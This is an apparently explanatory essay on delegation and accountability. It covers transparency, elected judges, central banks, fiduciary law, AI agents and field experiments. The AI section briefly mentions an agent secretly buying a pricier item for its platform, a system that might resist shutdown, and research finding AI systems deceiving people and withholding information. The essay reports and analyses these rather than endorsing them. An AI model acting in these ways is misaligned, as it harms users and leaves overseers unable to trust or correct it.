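Openness does not always help either. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2004; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005), Prat distinguishes information about an agent's action from information about its consequences. Seeing the action can hurt the principal, because the agent then ignores useful private information and does what people expect an able agent to do. Prat finds that this conformism weakens discipline, because the decision is less likely to be right, and selection, because the principal finds it harder to judge the agent's ability afterwards.

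The ordinary politician example shows why information about results has the opposite effect. If voters can see whether the policy worked, they will raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is an expert to 57 percent after a success and lower it to zero after a failure. A politician advised not to regulate now has a two-in-three chance of looking good by following the advice and only a one-in-three chance by regulating, so following it is best for both the politician's reputation and the public.

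Prat suggests this could explain why mutual funds tended to outperform pension funds, whose clients usually see more of what the manager buys. A manager who expects clients to question each purchase has a reason to buy what everyone else is buying. The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

It is often hard to reveal results without revealing decisions. Gersen and Stephenson point out that the same newspapers report what a government did and how it turned out. Showing only some of the results can also backfire. If voters see a policy's short-term effects long before its later effects, officials will favour policies that look good early, much as managers favour whatever a distorted performance measure rewards.

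Psychologists have studied a related choice between holding people accountable for how they reach a decision and for how it turns out. Most of the early experiments favoured judging the process. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) asked students to choose which of a brewery's products should get extra marketing money, told them that their choice had done badly, and asked them to divide a further sum. Students who expected to have to justify their way of deciding put less of the new money into the failing product. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. They must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, has views they do not know, and cares about accuracy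 and how they reached the decision. People who know what the audience thinks tend to pander by agreeing with it.

Later work narrowed the case for judging people by their process. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability helped when people only had to add up separate pieces of information, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a long forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for following good forecasting practice, and the difference grew over time. Those held accountable for their process were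 better at sharing what they knew. The researchers report that combining the two kept some of the benefits of each.

These results don't contradict Prat's, because a principal who hears the reasons for a decision has more to judge than the decision itself. An expert reader can tell a good argument for an unpopular option from a bad one. Forecasters also get many clear results within months, so luck largely averages out. An official who makes one big decision whose effects take ten years to appear gets no such feedback, so the principal may only be able to judge the process.

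### Judges who face elections

Elected judges in the United States offer a test of the theory, because they hear similar cases throughout their terms as the next election approaches. In *Crime, punishment, and politics*, Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013) compared the sentences that 265 Washington State judges gave for similar serious crimes at different points in their four-year election cycle, using cases from 1995 to 2006. According to The Spokesman-Review, the researchers expected the pressure to peak just before the election for judges with an opponent, and just before the filing deadline for judges without one. The same newspaper reports that in national surveys from 1972 to 2006, about 83 percent of respondents thought that courts were not harsh enough, so a judge who wanted to please voters would lean toward harsher sentences.

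Sentences were around 10 percent longer at the end of the election cycle than at the beginning. A crime that brought five years just after an election would bring about five and a half just before the next one. Berdejó and Yuchtman traced much of the difference to judges using their discretion to sentence above the range in the state's guidelines, which they did 50 percent more often by the end of the cycle.

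This is good evidence that elections influence judges, but it does not show whether elections improve sentencing. Judges may be too lenient when voters aren't paying attention, and an approaching election may correct this. Still, what an offender deserves does not depend on the date of the next election, so sentences at one end of the cycle or the other must be wrong.

Dippel and Poyker's *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing* collected data from ten states and found the effect only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. Competition seemed to explain the difference. Judges gave harsher sentences during competitive campaigns, but in some states sitting judges rarely face a challenger, so elections pose little threat to them.

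Elected prosecutors show a similar pattern. *Prosecutor Politics* (2021) estimates that an election year changes prison admissions by about as much as replacing a typical prosecutor with one harsher than 80 percent of those in the same state. The effect was larger in contested elections, and it declined between 1986 and 2006 as public opinion on punishment softened. This decline suggests that prosecutors were responding to what voters wanted, not just busier in election years.

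Other studies compare elected officials with appointed ones. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Besley and Payne, which found that people filed more employment discrimination claims in states where judges face re-election, presumably because they expected those judges to be more generous. Besley and Coate found that households paid less for electricity in states that elect their utility regulators. Lower prices alone do not show whether elections keep regulators from siding with the industry or lead them to please current customers at the expense of future investment.

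### Central banks

Setting interest rates has nearly all the features that favour a protected official in Maskin and Tirole's model. The subject is technical, and the public feels a rise in rates at once, while lower inflation may take a year or more to appear. But the best-known argument for independent central banks concerns a temptation that everybody can foresee, so it applies even when the public is well informed.

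Suppose a government would like output to be 2 percent above its normal level. It can raise output only by creating more inflation than people expected when they agreed wages and prices. Let π be inflation, in points above the ideal rate, πᵉ the inflation that people expected, and s a shock that is equally likely to be 3 or −3. Output, as a percentage above normal, is

y = π − πᵉ − s,

and the loss to the public is

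π² + (y − 2)².

If people expect no inflation, the government will create some to raise output. People know this, so they expect inflation from the start. Only an expectation of 2 points is correct on average, so the public gets 2 points of inflation and no extra output.

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker gives output a weight w below 1, average inflation falls to 2w. But the banker also does less to protect output from shocks.

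| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, w = 1 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 12.5 |
| Conservative banker, w = 0.43 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10.0 |
| Banker who ignores output, w = 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 13.0 |
| Banker with w = 1 and Walsh's contract | 0 | −1.5 | 8.5 |

The best banker in this example gives output a little under half the weight that the public does. Appointing one who ignored output completely would be slightly worse than leaving the government in charge.

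Rogoff's solution works only if the government cannot easily dismiss the banker. Otherwise, it could wait until people had agreed to low wages and prices, then replace the banker with someone more willing to create inflation. People would foresee this too. Maskin and Tirole note that most earlier economic arguments for unaccountable officials relied on this kind of commitment.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found that suitably penalizing a banker for inflation can work better than appointing a conservative one. The banker in the last row of the table has the same preferences as the public but also loses 4 units for each point of inflation. This penalty exactly cancels the temptation to create inflation and leaves the banker just as willing to cushion a shock. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that the contract only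 moves the temptation to the government, which wanted the extra inflation and has to enforce the penalty.

The two proposals give the banker different kinds of independence. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes the freedom to set the goal from the freedom to choose the means. Rogoff's banker pursues a personal goal that differs from the public's, while Walsh's banker chooses only the means and answers for the result. The Bank of England also chooses only the means. The government sets an inflation target of 2 percent, the Bank sets interest rates, and the governor must write an open letter explaining any miss of more than a percentage point. New Zealand's 1989 law went further by letting the government dismiss the governor for missing an agreed target, which tied the threat of dismissal to results rather than to particular decisions.

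Early evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation looked very strong. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence, so low inflation did not seem to come at the expense of output.

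But a country where people strongly oppose inflation will probably have both low inflation and an independent central bank. Posen (1993) argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* that the financial sector's opposition to inflation explained both. Legal independence is also a poor measure of actual independence where governments ignore the law. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often.

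Dismissals could be the cause of that inflation or a response to it. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan found in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008) that high inflation makes dismissal more likely. The order of events is clear at least in Turkey, where President Erdoğan dismissed the central bank's governor in March 2021, two days after the bank had raised its main interest rate to 19 percent. Under a new governor, the bank cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of the year, and inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising worldwide, but few other countries had inflation nearly that high. Protection from dismissal seems likely to lower inflation where politicians would otherwise interfere, though the early comparisons probably exaggerated how much.

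### The US Supreme Court on removal

Many American agencies have had a weaker version of a central bank's protection. Congress let the president dismiss their leaders only "for cause", usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or serious misconduct. This rule holds officials accountable for their conduct but not their votes. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended this protection for one agency, casting doubt on it at dozens of others, but kept it for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

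The first case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025. He wrote that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the agency's commissioners from dismissal without cause.

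The majority's best argument is that the president's power to dismiss commissioners keeps agencies accountable to voters. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, partly so that people know whom to blame. Voters cannot dismiss a commissioner, and if the president can't either, no elected official is fully responsible for an agency that makes binding rules, judges whether companies have broken them and takes companies to court. Chief Justice Roberts added that agencies free of the president often become more dependent on Congress. He also saw no natural limit to Slaughter's position, which would let Congress put most of the government beyond the president's control.

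Justice Sotomayor's dissent replied that the Constitution does not mention removing such officials, and that Congress and presidents had agreed to protect some of them for well over a century. Its best argument draws on the 1935 decision, which reasoned that nobody who can be dismissed at another person's pleasure can be relied on to resist that person's will. Congress wanted some decisions to depend on expertise, whoever was president. It might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

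Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared that last concern but drew a different conclusion. The president now controls powers that Congress had meant for independent bodies, and could veto any attempt to take them back. Gorsuch wanted the courts to return those powers to Congress and to judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists milder options. Congress could, for example, require some agencies to have a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote, to act. Where seats are divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would require the president's appointees to persuade at least one member of the other party. These rules limit an agency's discretion without protecting anyone from dismissal.

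The second case began in August 2025, when the president tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations of mortgage fraud. Cook has denied the allegations (Fortune, 2026). In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while the lawsuit continued. The majority held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before any dismissal, and that she had received neither. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify removing her.

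The government argued that only the president could decide what counted as cause, and that even if courts could review the decision, the standard was very low. The Supreme Court majority thought this would effectively let the president dismiss governors at will, because almost anyone has made some mistake that a president could use as a pretext. Governors would know this, and it would weigh on them when they voted on interest rates. The court therefore said that cause must meet a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

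The strongest argument for the president comes from the reasoning in Slaughter's case. The Federal Reserve also makes and enforces rules for private banks, so it is hard to see why its governors should be the exception. Axios reported in *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025) that Justice Kagan had made a similar point in an earlier dissent, writing that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same foundations as that of other agencies. Kagan wanted to protect all of these agencies, but her argument could equally be used to remove protection from all of them. The majority replied that Congress had put the first national banks largely beyond the president's control from 1791, because the founders feared that even a suspicion of political interference would destroy confidence in the currency.

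## How legal duties fill the gaps

The contract between head office and its manager may not forbid the manager to buy a warehouse site privately and sell it to the company at a profit. Head office can still object, because the manager is legally its agent, and the law forbids agents to make secret profits. Lawyers call the manager a fiduciary, meaning someone who must use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit. A fiduciary's duties are general, so they can cover a scheme that nobody foresaw.

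*An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) describes how fiduciary duties let a principal delegate without a list of instructions. An agent with broad powers can act without asking first. The principal can later ask a court whether the agent acted in the principal's interest, and the risk of having to pay damages gives the agent a reason to do so.

Trustees, company directors and lawyers are always fiduciaries. Courts also impose fiduciary duties on other people who hold similar power. Investment advisers are not automatically fiduciaries, but in *Burdett v. Miller* (1992) an American appeals court treated one as a fiduciary because the adviser had claimed to be expert and trustworthy and the client had no way to check the advice.

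### Rules and standards

A lawmaker can say in advance exactly what people must do, or set a general standard and let courts decide later what it required. "Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, while a standard costs more to use because people have to predict a court's decision and the court then has to make it.

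Suppose head office wants to control how its managers choose suppliers. A detailed rule costs $80,000 to research and write, and then $200 to apply to each choice. A standard such as "choose reasonably" costs nothing to write, but each choice costs $1,000 to think through and review. The rule is cheaper for more than 100 choices, so a chain with 500 branches should probably write it, and a company opening one warehouse should not. A standard also suits events that may never happen, because nobody works out an answer unless one is needed.

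According to Kaplow, rules also influence behaviour more when it is cheaper to find out what they require. A manager who would have to pay a lawyer $5,000 to learn what "reasonably" means may just guess.

People often complain that rules forbid too much or too little. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when somebody decides what it requires. A $60 million ceiling for every market is crude mainly because it is simple. Head office could write a different ceiling for each type of market, and a court applying a standard could be just as crude if it looked at only one or two facts. But even a very detailed rule cannot deal sensibly with an event that nobody imagined.

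Fiduciary law uses both standards and rules. Sitkoff describes broad duties of loyalty and care, which are standards, and more specific rules for recurring situations. For example, agents must keep the principal's property separate from their own, so a court does not have to decide in each case whether mixing the two was disloyal.

### Working out what the principal wants

Agents have a duty of obedience, which means following lawful instructions and staying within their authority. Since instructions are never complete, that authority includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In 1999, for example, an American court held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

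*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a smaller example. At 3 p.m., an employer hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, because the document was urgent and the employer gave no other directions. If so, the employer must repay the $150. If the employer had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have to bear the extra $50.

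The agent must actually believe that the principal would want the action, and that belief must be reasonable. An assistant who knows that this employer never pays for couriers has no authority to use one, even if most employers would approve. An assistant who sincerely thinks that the document justifies hiring a helicopter probably has no authority either. The court considers what the agent knew at the time, so a principal who gave an agent wide discretion must accept a reasonable choice even if it turns out badly.

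When an instruction is unclear, the agent may have a duty to ask. But frequent questions defeat the purpose of delegating, so the law cannot require the agent to ask every time.

A private limit on a manager's authority may not protect the principal against outsiders. Suppose head office makes the manager a vice president, supplies company order forms and privately forbids any contract over $60 million. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a builder who reasonably relies on the title and the forms can hold the company to a $70 million contract. Head office can still try to recover its loss from the manager.

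### Loyalty, disclosure and care

The duty of loyalty requires agents to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. They may not compete with the principal, help the other side in a deal or use confidential information for themselves. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal was willing to pay that much.

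Frankel's dictionary entry *Fiduciary Duties* notes that fiduciaries must give up such profits even if the other party suffered no injury. This rule encourages openness, though it may look like a windfall for the principal. Suppose the manager buys the warehouse site for $2.5 million and sells it to the company for $3 million, a fair price. If the manager had to pay only for the company's loss, the manager would owe nothing. Because the manager must hand over the $500,000 profit, the only safe way to keep it is to tell head office about the conflict first and get its consent.

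This deterrent is weak when the company is unlikely to find out. If it discovers one secret deal in four, and the manager only has to return the profit, the manager still keeps $375,000 on average. American courts can also make disloyal agents forfeit their compensation and pay punitive damages, which gives them more to lose.

The duty of disclosure covers more than conflicts of interest. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work, including the agent's own breaches of duty. In principle, the manager must tell head office about anything important they learn about the new market. But it is hard to prove what a manager knew, and some of that knowledge will be local judgement that nobody can put in a report. The duty probably does more to discourage managers from hiding documents than to get their knowledge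 to head office.

The duty of care requires the agent to act as a reasonable person would in the same position. If the agent has special skills, the standard is a reasonable person with those skills. A manager who tries hard but does the job incompetently may therefore breach the duty. Because the court judges the manager's conduct, a careful manager whose warehouse fails through bad luck has not breached it.

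A court can enforce a duty of care even though it could not enforce a clause that told the manager to "invest the right amount". It may never learn how much investment the market warranted, but it can find out whether the manager visited the market, read the surveyor's report or owned shares in the builder.

### The business judgment rule

American courts are especially reluctant to second-guess company directors. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was in the company's interest. Unless a shareholder shows otherwise, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise.

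*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) concerned the Chicago Cubs, the only major league baseball team that did not play home games at night. A minority shareholder argued that floodlights would bring bigger crowds and reduce the team's losses. He said Philip Wrigley, the president and majority owner, refused to install them because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It added that it was not saying the directors had made the right decision.

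In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), by contrast, the directors of Trans Union lost even though they had agreed to sell the company for almost 50% above its market price. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting called at short notice, relying on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. They did not read the agreement or ask for a proper valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves. It did not find that the price was too low.

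Courts are willing to examine the merits of a decision when a conflict of interest gives them reason to doubt the directors' motives. For example, if directors sell their own land to the company, they may have to prove that they dealt fairly and charged a fair price, unless independent directors or shareholders approved the sale with full information.

One reason for leaving other decisions alone is that judges know less about business than directors do, and already know how the decision turned out. Another is that liability would make directors too cautious. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain $30 million or lose $10 million, and a director owns 1 percent of the company. The company's expected gain is $10 million, and the director's share is $100,000. If the project fails and there is even a 5 percent chance that a court will then make the director pay the whole loss, the director's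 expected liability from approving the project is $250,000, so the director would reject a project that the shareholders want. William Allen, the head of Delaware's business court, made this argument in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996).

The rule gives directors discretion but holds them accountable for their motives and for how they reached a decision. It may also lead them to hold long meetings and commission expensive reports mainly to create evidence for a future court. The rule limits only the courts, so head office can still judge the merits of an investment when deciding whether to pay its manager a bonus.

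In 1986, Delaware let companies free their directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for breaches of the duty of loyalty.

### Is loyalty just another contract term?

Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, argued that fiduciary duties are the terms the parties would have written if bargaining over every situation had cost nothing. On this view, these duties are ordinary contractual obligations with no special moral basis. Head office and the manager would both have agreed to ban secret land deals, because head office can pay a higher salary to a manager it does not have to watch so closely. The view explains why duties differ between relationships and why the principal can consent to a conflict of interest.

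Asking what the parties would have agreed to is less helpful when they might have agreed to either of two terms. In 1902, a man named Salmon took a twenty-year lease on a New York hotel. Meinhard paid half the costs in return for a share of the profits, and Salmon managed the business. Shortly before the lease ended, the owner of the site offered Salmon a new lease on a much larger property. Salmon accepted without telling Meinhard, and their agreement had no clause about what would happen after the first lease.

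In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), New York's highest court voted 4–3 to give Meinhard almost half of the new lease. The dissenting judges thought the two men's venture covered only one lease, and they may well have been right about what the men would have agreed to. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, focused on Salmon's silence, which had denied Meinhard any chance to compete. He wrote that a fiduciary owes "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", a stricter standard than the morals of the marketplace.

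People who share Cardozo's view think loyalty is a distinct moral and legal commitment. They can point out that someone who breaks an ordinary contract usually pays for the other side's loss and keeps any remaining profit, while a disloyal fiduciary must give up the profit. The parties also cannot waive some fiduciary duties, which is strange if the duties are only terms they would have chosen.

Sitkoff offers economic explanations for both features. Taking away the profit encourages disclosure, as with the warehouse site. Mandatory duties protect people who might sign away more than they realize, and let outsiders know what kind of relationship they are dealing with. A bank, for example, can rely on every trustee having certain basic obligations. So neither feature proves that loyalty is more than a contract term.

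The two views differ most over an agent that is sure it won't be caught. If that agent is committed to the principal's interests, it still has a reason to be loyal even though the threat of liability gives it none. A principal that delegates because it cannot check the work therefore has good reason to want an agent with that commitment, whichever view of the law is right.

### Implied terms for AI systems

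*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this analysis to AI systems trained with a reward function, which is a formula that scores what the system does. It argues that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Its designers cannot think of every situation, have limited time and do not know how to express some goals in code.

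The paper's main example is a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, so when someone puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract did not mention one. The worker understands that the job has implied terms, and that breaking the vase could reduce their pay, hurt their reputation or make them feel guilty.

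Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building systems that predict what the surrounding community would condemn and count that condemnation against an action. They did not think that designers could solve the problem by programming in a list of social norms. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, the worker should perhaps ignore the vase, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. Their approach is closer to a legal standard than to a rule. It was a research proposal, and they reported no test of it.

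Riedl and Desai observe that training language models to follow instructions also makes them better at inferring what a user left out. But some instructions leave out a great deal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying what to sell, which customers to target or which marketing methods are acceptable. Kolt suggests that an agent designed to be uncertain about its user's goals would be more likely to ask.

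Even a simple purchase can raise the question of implied authority. One shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A user who asks for eggs presumably wants the best price, but Riedl and Desai point out that after an outbreak of bird flu it may be hard to say what price is too high.

Loyalty is a less obvious problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai see a real risk of this because AI agents take instructions from the companies that provide them as well as from users. OpenAI's published guidelines of February 2025 ranked platform and developer instructions above those of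 users. Riedl and Desai propose training AI agents to be loyal to the user within the law, and to disclose whom they represent.

Kolt thinks loyalty to one user is too narrow a goal, because an agent running an online shop might harm other people through unfair pricing or pollution. Desai and Riedl object that asking an agent to balance everyone's interests gives it no way to settle conflicts between them. The law of human agents partly resolves this problem. It requires loyalty to the principal, but other laws protect outsiders, and no principal can authorize an agent to break them. This approach protects outsiders only to the extent that those other laws do.

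### An agent with nothing to lose

Legal duties influence human agents partly because those who breach them can lose money, a job or their reputation. An AI system has no assets or career in the usual sense. Developers do give AI systems negative scores during training, but Desai and Riedl warn against treating these as pain or punishment. The scores change how the system behaves later, and a court cannot use them to punish it for what it has already done.

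Developers could try to build a system that cared about its own money, but Kolt points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. A system that valued its own freedom might also resist being shut down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal avoids some of these problems because their system would treat wrongdoing as bad in itself, much as a person feels guilt. Its loyalty would be more like a commitment than a response to the threat of a lawsuit.

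Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which threats cannot fix. However, some research that Kolt cites has found AI systems deceiving people and strategically withholding information. This makes it hard to accept Desai and Riedl's view that software has little room to disobey a requirement to inform its principal. Since a report written by the agent is only as reliable as the agent, their view is more plausible if separate software automatically records what the agent does.

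Desai and Riedl would rely more on limits that apply before the agent acts. An AI agent usually buys things through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The seller's API can require an identified account and a valid card, so a purchase above the card's limit fails. The card and the API in effect give the agent a delegation set it cannot easily exceed. Kaplow's reasoning also supports such rules, because one system may face the same kind of choice millions of times.

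These limits would not stop the disloyal $450 purchase, which passes every check. Riedl and Desai acknowledge that the limits also do little about promises an agent makes before a sale, or about agents that hide whom they work for. Some programs, for example, book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody buys. The restaurant cannot sue the program, whereas a human agent who conceals the principal becomes personally liable on the contract.

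Someone harmed by an AI agent can only sue a person or a company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case was fairly easy because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website. When a shopping agent makes a disputed $450 purchase, the user, the platform and the developer may all have influenced it. To decide who should pay, a court would need to know whether the purchase resulted from the user's vague request, the developer's training or the platform's secret instructions.

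## What happens when real agents are given more autonomy

In Fehr and colleagues' laboratory experiments, people kept control more often than was good for them, but their agents had no chance to steal money or give a contract to a friend. Governments restrict their officials largely because they fear such theft and favoritism. Field studies of officials and managers with more freedom have found mixed results, which depend partly on who would otherwise have been checking them.

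### Buying paper and pens in Punjab

Every government office in Punjab, Pakistan, has a procurement officer who buys supplies for the staff. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues ran an experiment with about 600 of these officers in 26 of the province's 36 districts. Over two years, they collected data on more than 20,000 purchases of 25 common goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products. Offices paid very different prices for the same things. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020) reports that they paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

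An officer normally collected quotes, chose a vendor, took delivery and then sent the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General, a federal auditor. The auditor had to approve the payment before the vendor was paid, and could keep asking for more documents. Far more officers said that incomplete paperwork would seriously harm their careers than said overpaying would. Yet under the government's own rules, the purpose of purchasing is value for money, so the officers were being judged by a poor measure of performance.

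Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One carried on as before, one could earn bonuses, one got more autonomy, and one got both.

The officers with more autonomy each received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without the monitor's approval, roughly a tenth of the average budget. For their other purchases, the finance department issued a fixed list of the documents that a monitor could demand. All the spending, including the cash, still faced the usual audit after the financial year. The officers could already choose their own vendors, so they mainly gained independence from the monitor, who could now block fewer of their choices. Part of this independence came from a new rule, since the list of documents limited the monitor's discretion.

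A committee ranked the officers twice a year to award the bonuses. The top 7.5 percent received two months' salary, the next 22.5 percent one month's and the next 45 percent half a month's. The researchers gave the committee a ranking based on prices, but the committee could change it.

Autonomy reduced prices by about 9 percent. Bonuses alone reduced them by 3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The officers bought the same kinds and quantities of goods as before, so the savings did not come from choosing cheaper varieties. Bandiera and colleagues found no sign that autonomy led to a few outrageous purchases, and if anything, the highest prices fell too. Had there been such purchases, a government might still have preferred strict rules, since one scandal can do more damage than many small overpayments.

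The bonuses had a small effect, but they still saved the government about $1.45 for every $1 it paid out. Adding bonuses to autonomy did not seem to help, and the estimated savings from the two together were half those from autonomy alone. This fits poorly with Holmstrom and Milgrom's view that authority should come with a stake in the results, although most of these bonuses were small and the committee's judgement may have made them hard to predict.

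### When the monitor is biased

A principal that cannot watch its agents has to hire someone to do it. That monitor is another agent, who may also be biased. In Punjab, a corrupt monitor could hold up a payment until somebody paid a bribe, and a lazy one could be slow. Either delay can raise prices, because vendors charge more if they expect to wait for their money.

Bandiera and colleagues call officers and monitors aligned if they act in the public interest, and misaligned if they are corrupt or lazy. They illustrate their model with the following prices, where 100 is the lowest price a vendor would accept.

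| | No monitor | Aligned monitor | Misaligned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

An aligned monitor makes a misaligned officer behave better, which lowers the price from 123 to 113. A misaligned monitor raises the price whether or not the officer is aligned. If the officer is also misaligned, the price is higher than if the officer acted alone, because both add to it.

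Suppose half of the officers and half of the monitors are misaligned, and every combination is equally common. The average price is then 121.5 with monitors and 111.5 without them, so removing the monitors saves 8 percent. Bonuses that made every officer behave like an aligned one would save only 3 percent, because the misaligned monitors would keep prices up. These savings are close to the experiment's results, although other proportions could produce similar ones.

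Monitoring is worthwhile only if monitors are much less likely than officers to be misaligned. If half of the officers are misaligned, monitoring lowers the average price only when fewer than one in six monitors is misaligned. Bandiera and colleagues point out that monitors and officers tend to come from the same culture and face the same temptations, so a government can't assume that its monitors will be more honest.

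To test the model, Bandiera and colleagues needed to know how obstructive each district's monitor was. They used the share of purchases that each monitor had approved in June of the first year, before the autonomy began. Offices in Punjab lose any money they have not spent by the end of June, so a monitor who holds the paperwork until then has a lot of power over them.

Autonomy had no effect on prices where monitors approved less than 22 percent of purchases in June, but it reduced prices by 15 to 20 percent under the most obstructive monitors. Bonuses, by contrast, reduced prices by 6 percent under prompt monitors and had no effect where monitors approved more than 48 percent of purchases in June, presumably because an officer there could do little to earn a bonus.

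Autonomy also made very long delays less common, but only under obstructive monitors. Faster payment cannot explain the whole saving. For it to do so, vendors would have to have been charging 242 percent annual interest, even if the cash let officers avoid six-month delays. Much of the rest seems to have come from the officers' own effort. Those with autonomy spent 16 percent more time on purchasing and less time negotiating with the monitor. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that agents work harder when nobody can overrule them.

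The evidence about monitors is weaker than the evidence that autonomy lowered prices overall. Bandiera and colleagues did not assign monitors at random, and they thought of this comparison only while the experiment was running. Districts with slow monitors may differ in other ways, although the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for offices that submitted paperwork late and for officers' purchasing performance in the first year.

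Even the overall result has limits. Officers got the cash and the list of documents together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The autonomy lasted only one year, and over a longer period it might attract dishonest people to the job, though it might also make monitoring jobs less attractive to people who want bribes. The goods were easy to compare, whereas an officer who buys roads or surgical equipment could accept poor quality in return for a bribe. All the officers had to enter their purchases in an online database, and researchers visited offices at random to check the entries, so even the officers with autonomy knew that someone could see what they had paid.

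### Unfinished projects in Nigeria and Ghana

Governments in many countries start projects they never finish. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied 4,700 projects run by the Nigerian civil service. They used independent engineers' assessments, rather than officials' own reports, to measure how much of each project was complete. They also surveyed the organizations responsible about how they managed their staff.

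In their working paper, Rasul and Rogger found that project completion rates were 18 percent higher in organizations that scored one standard deviation higher on staff autonomy, and 14 percent lower in those that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring. These differences are large, but there was plenty of room for improvement, since 38 percent of the projects had never started.

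Rasul and Rogger suggest that incentives did harm because officials had many tasks and the incentives were poorly targeted, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The incentives also depended partly on superiors' opinions, which gave officials a reason to try to impress their superiors.

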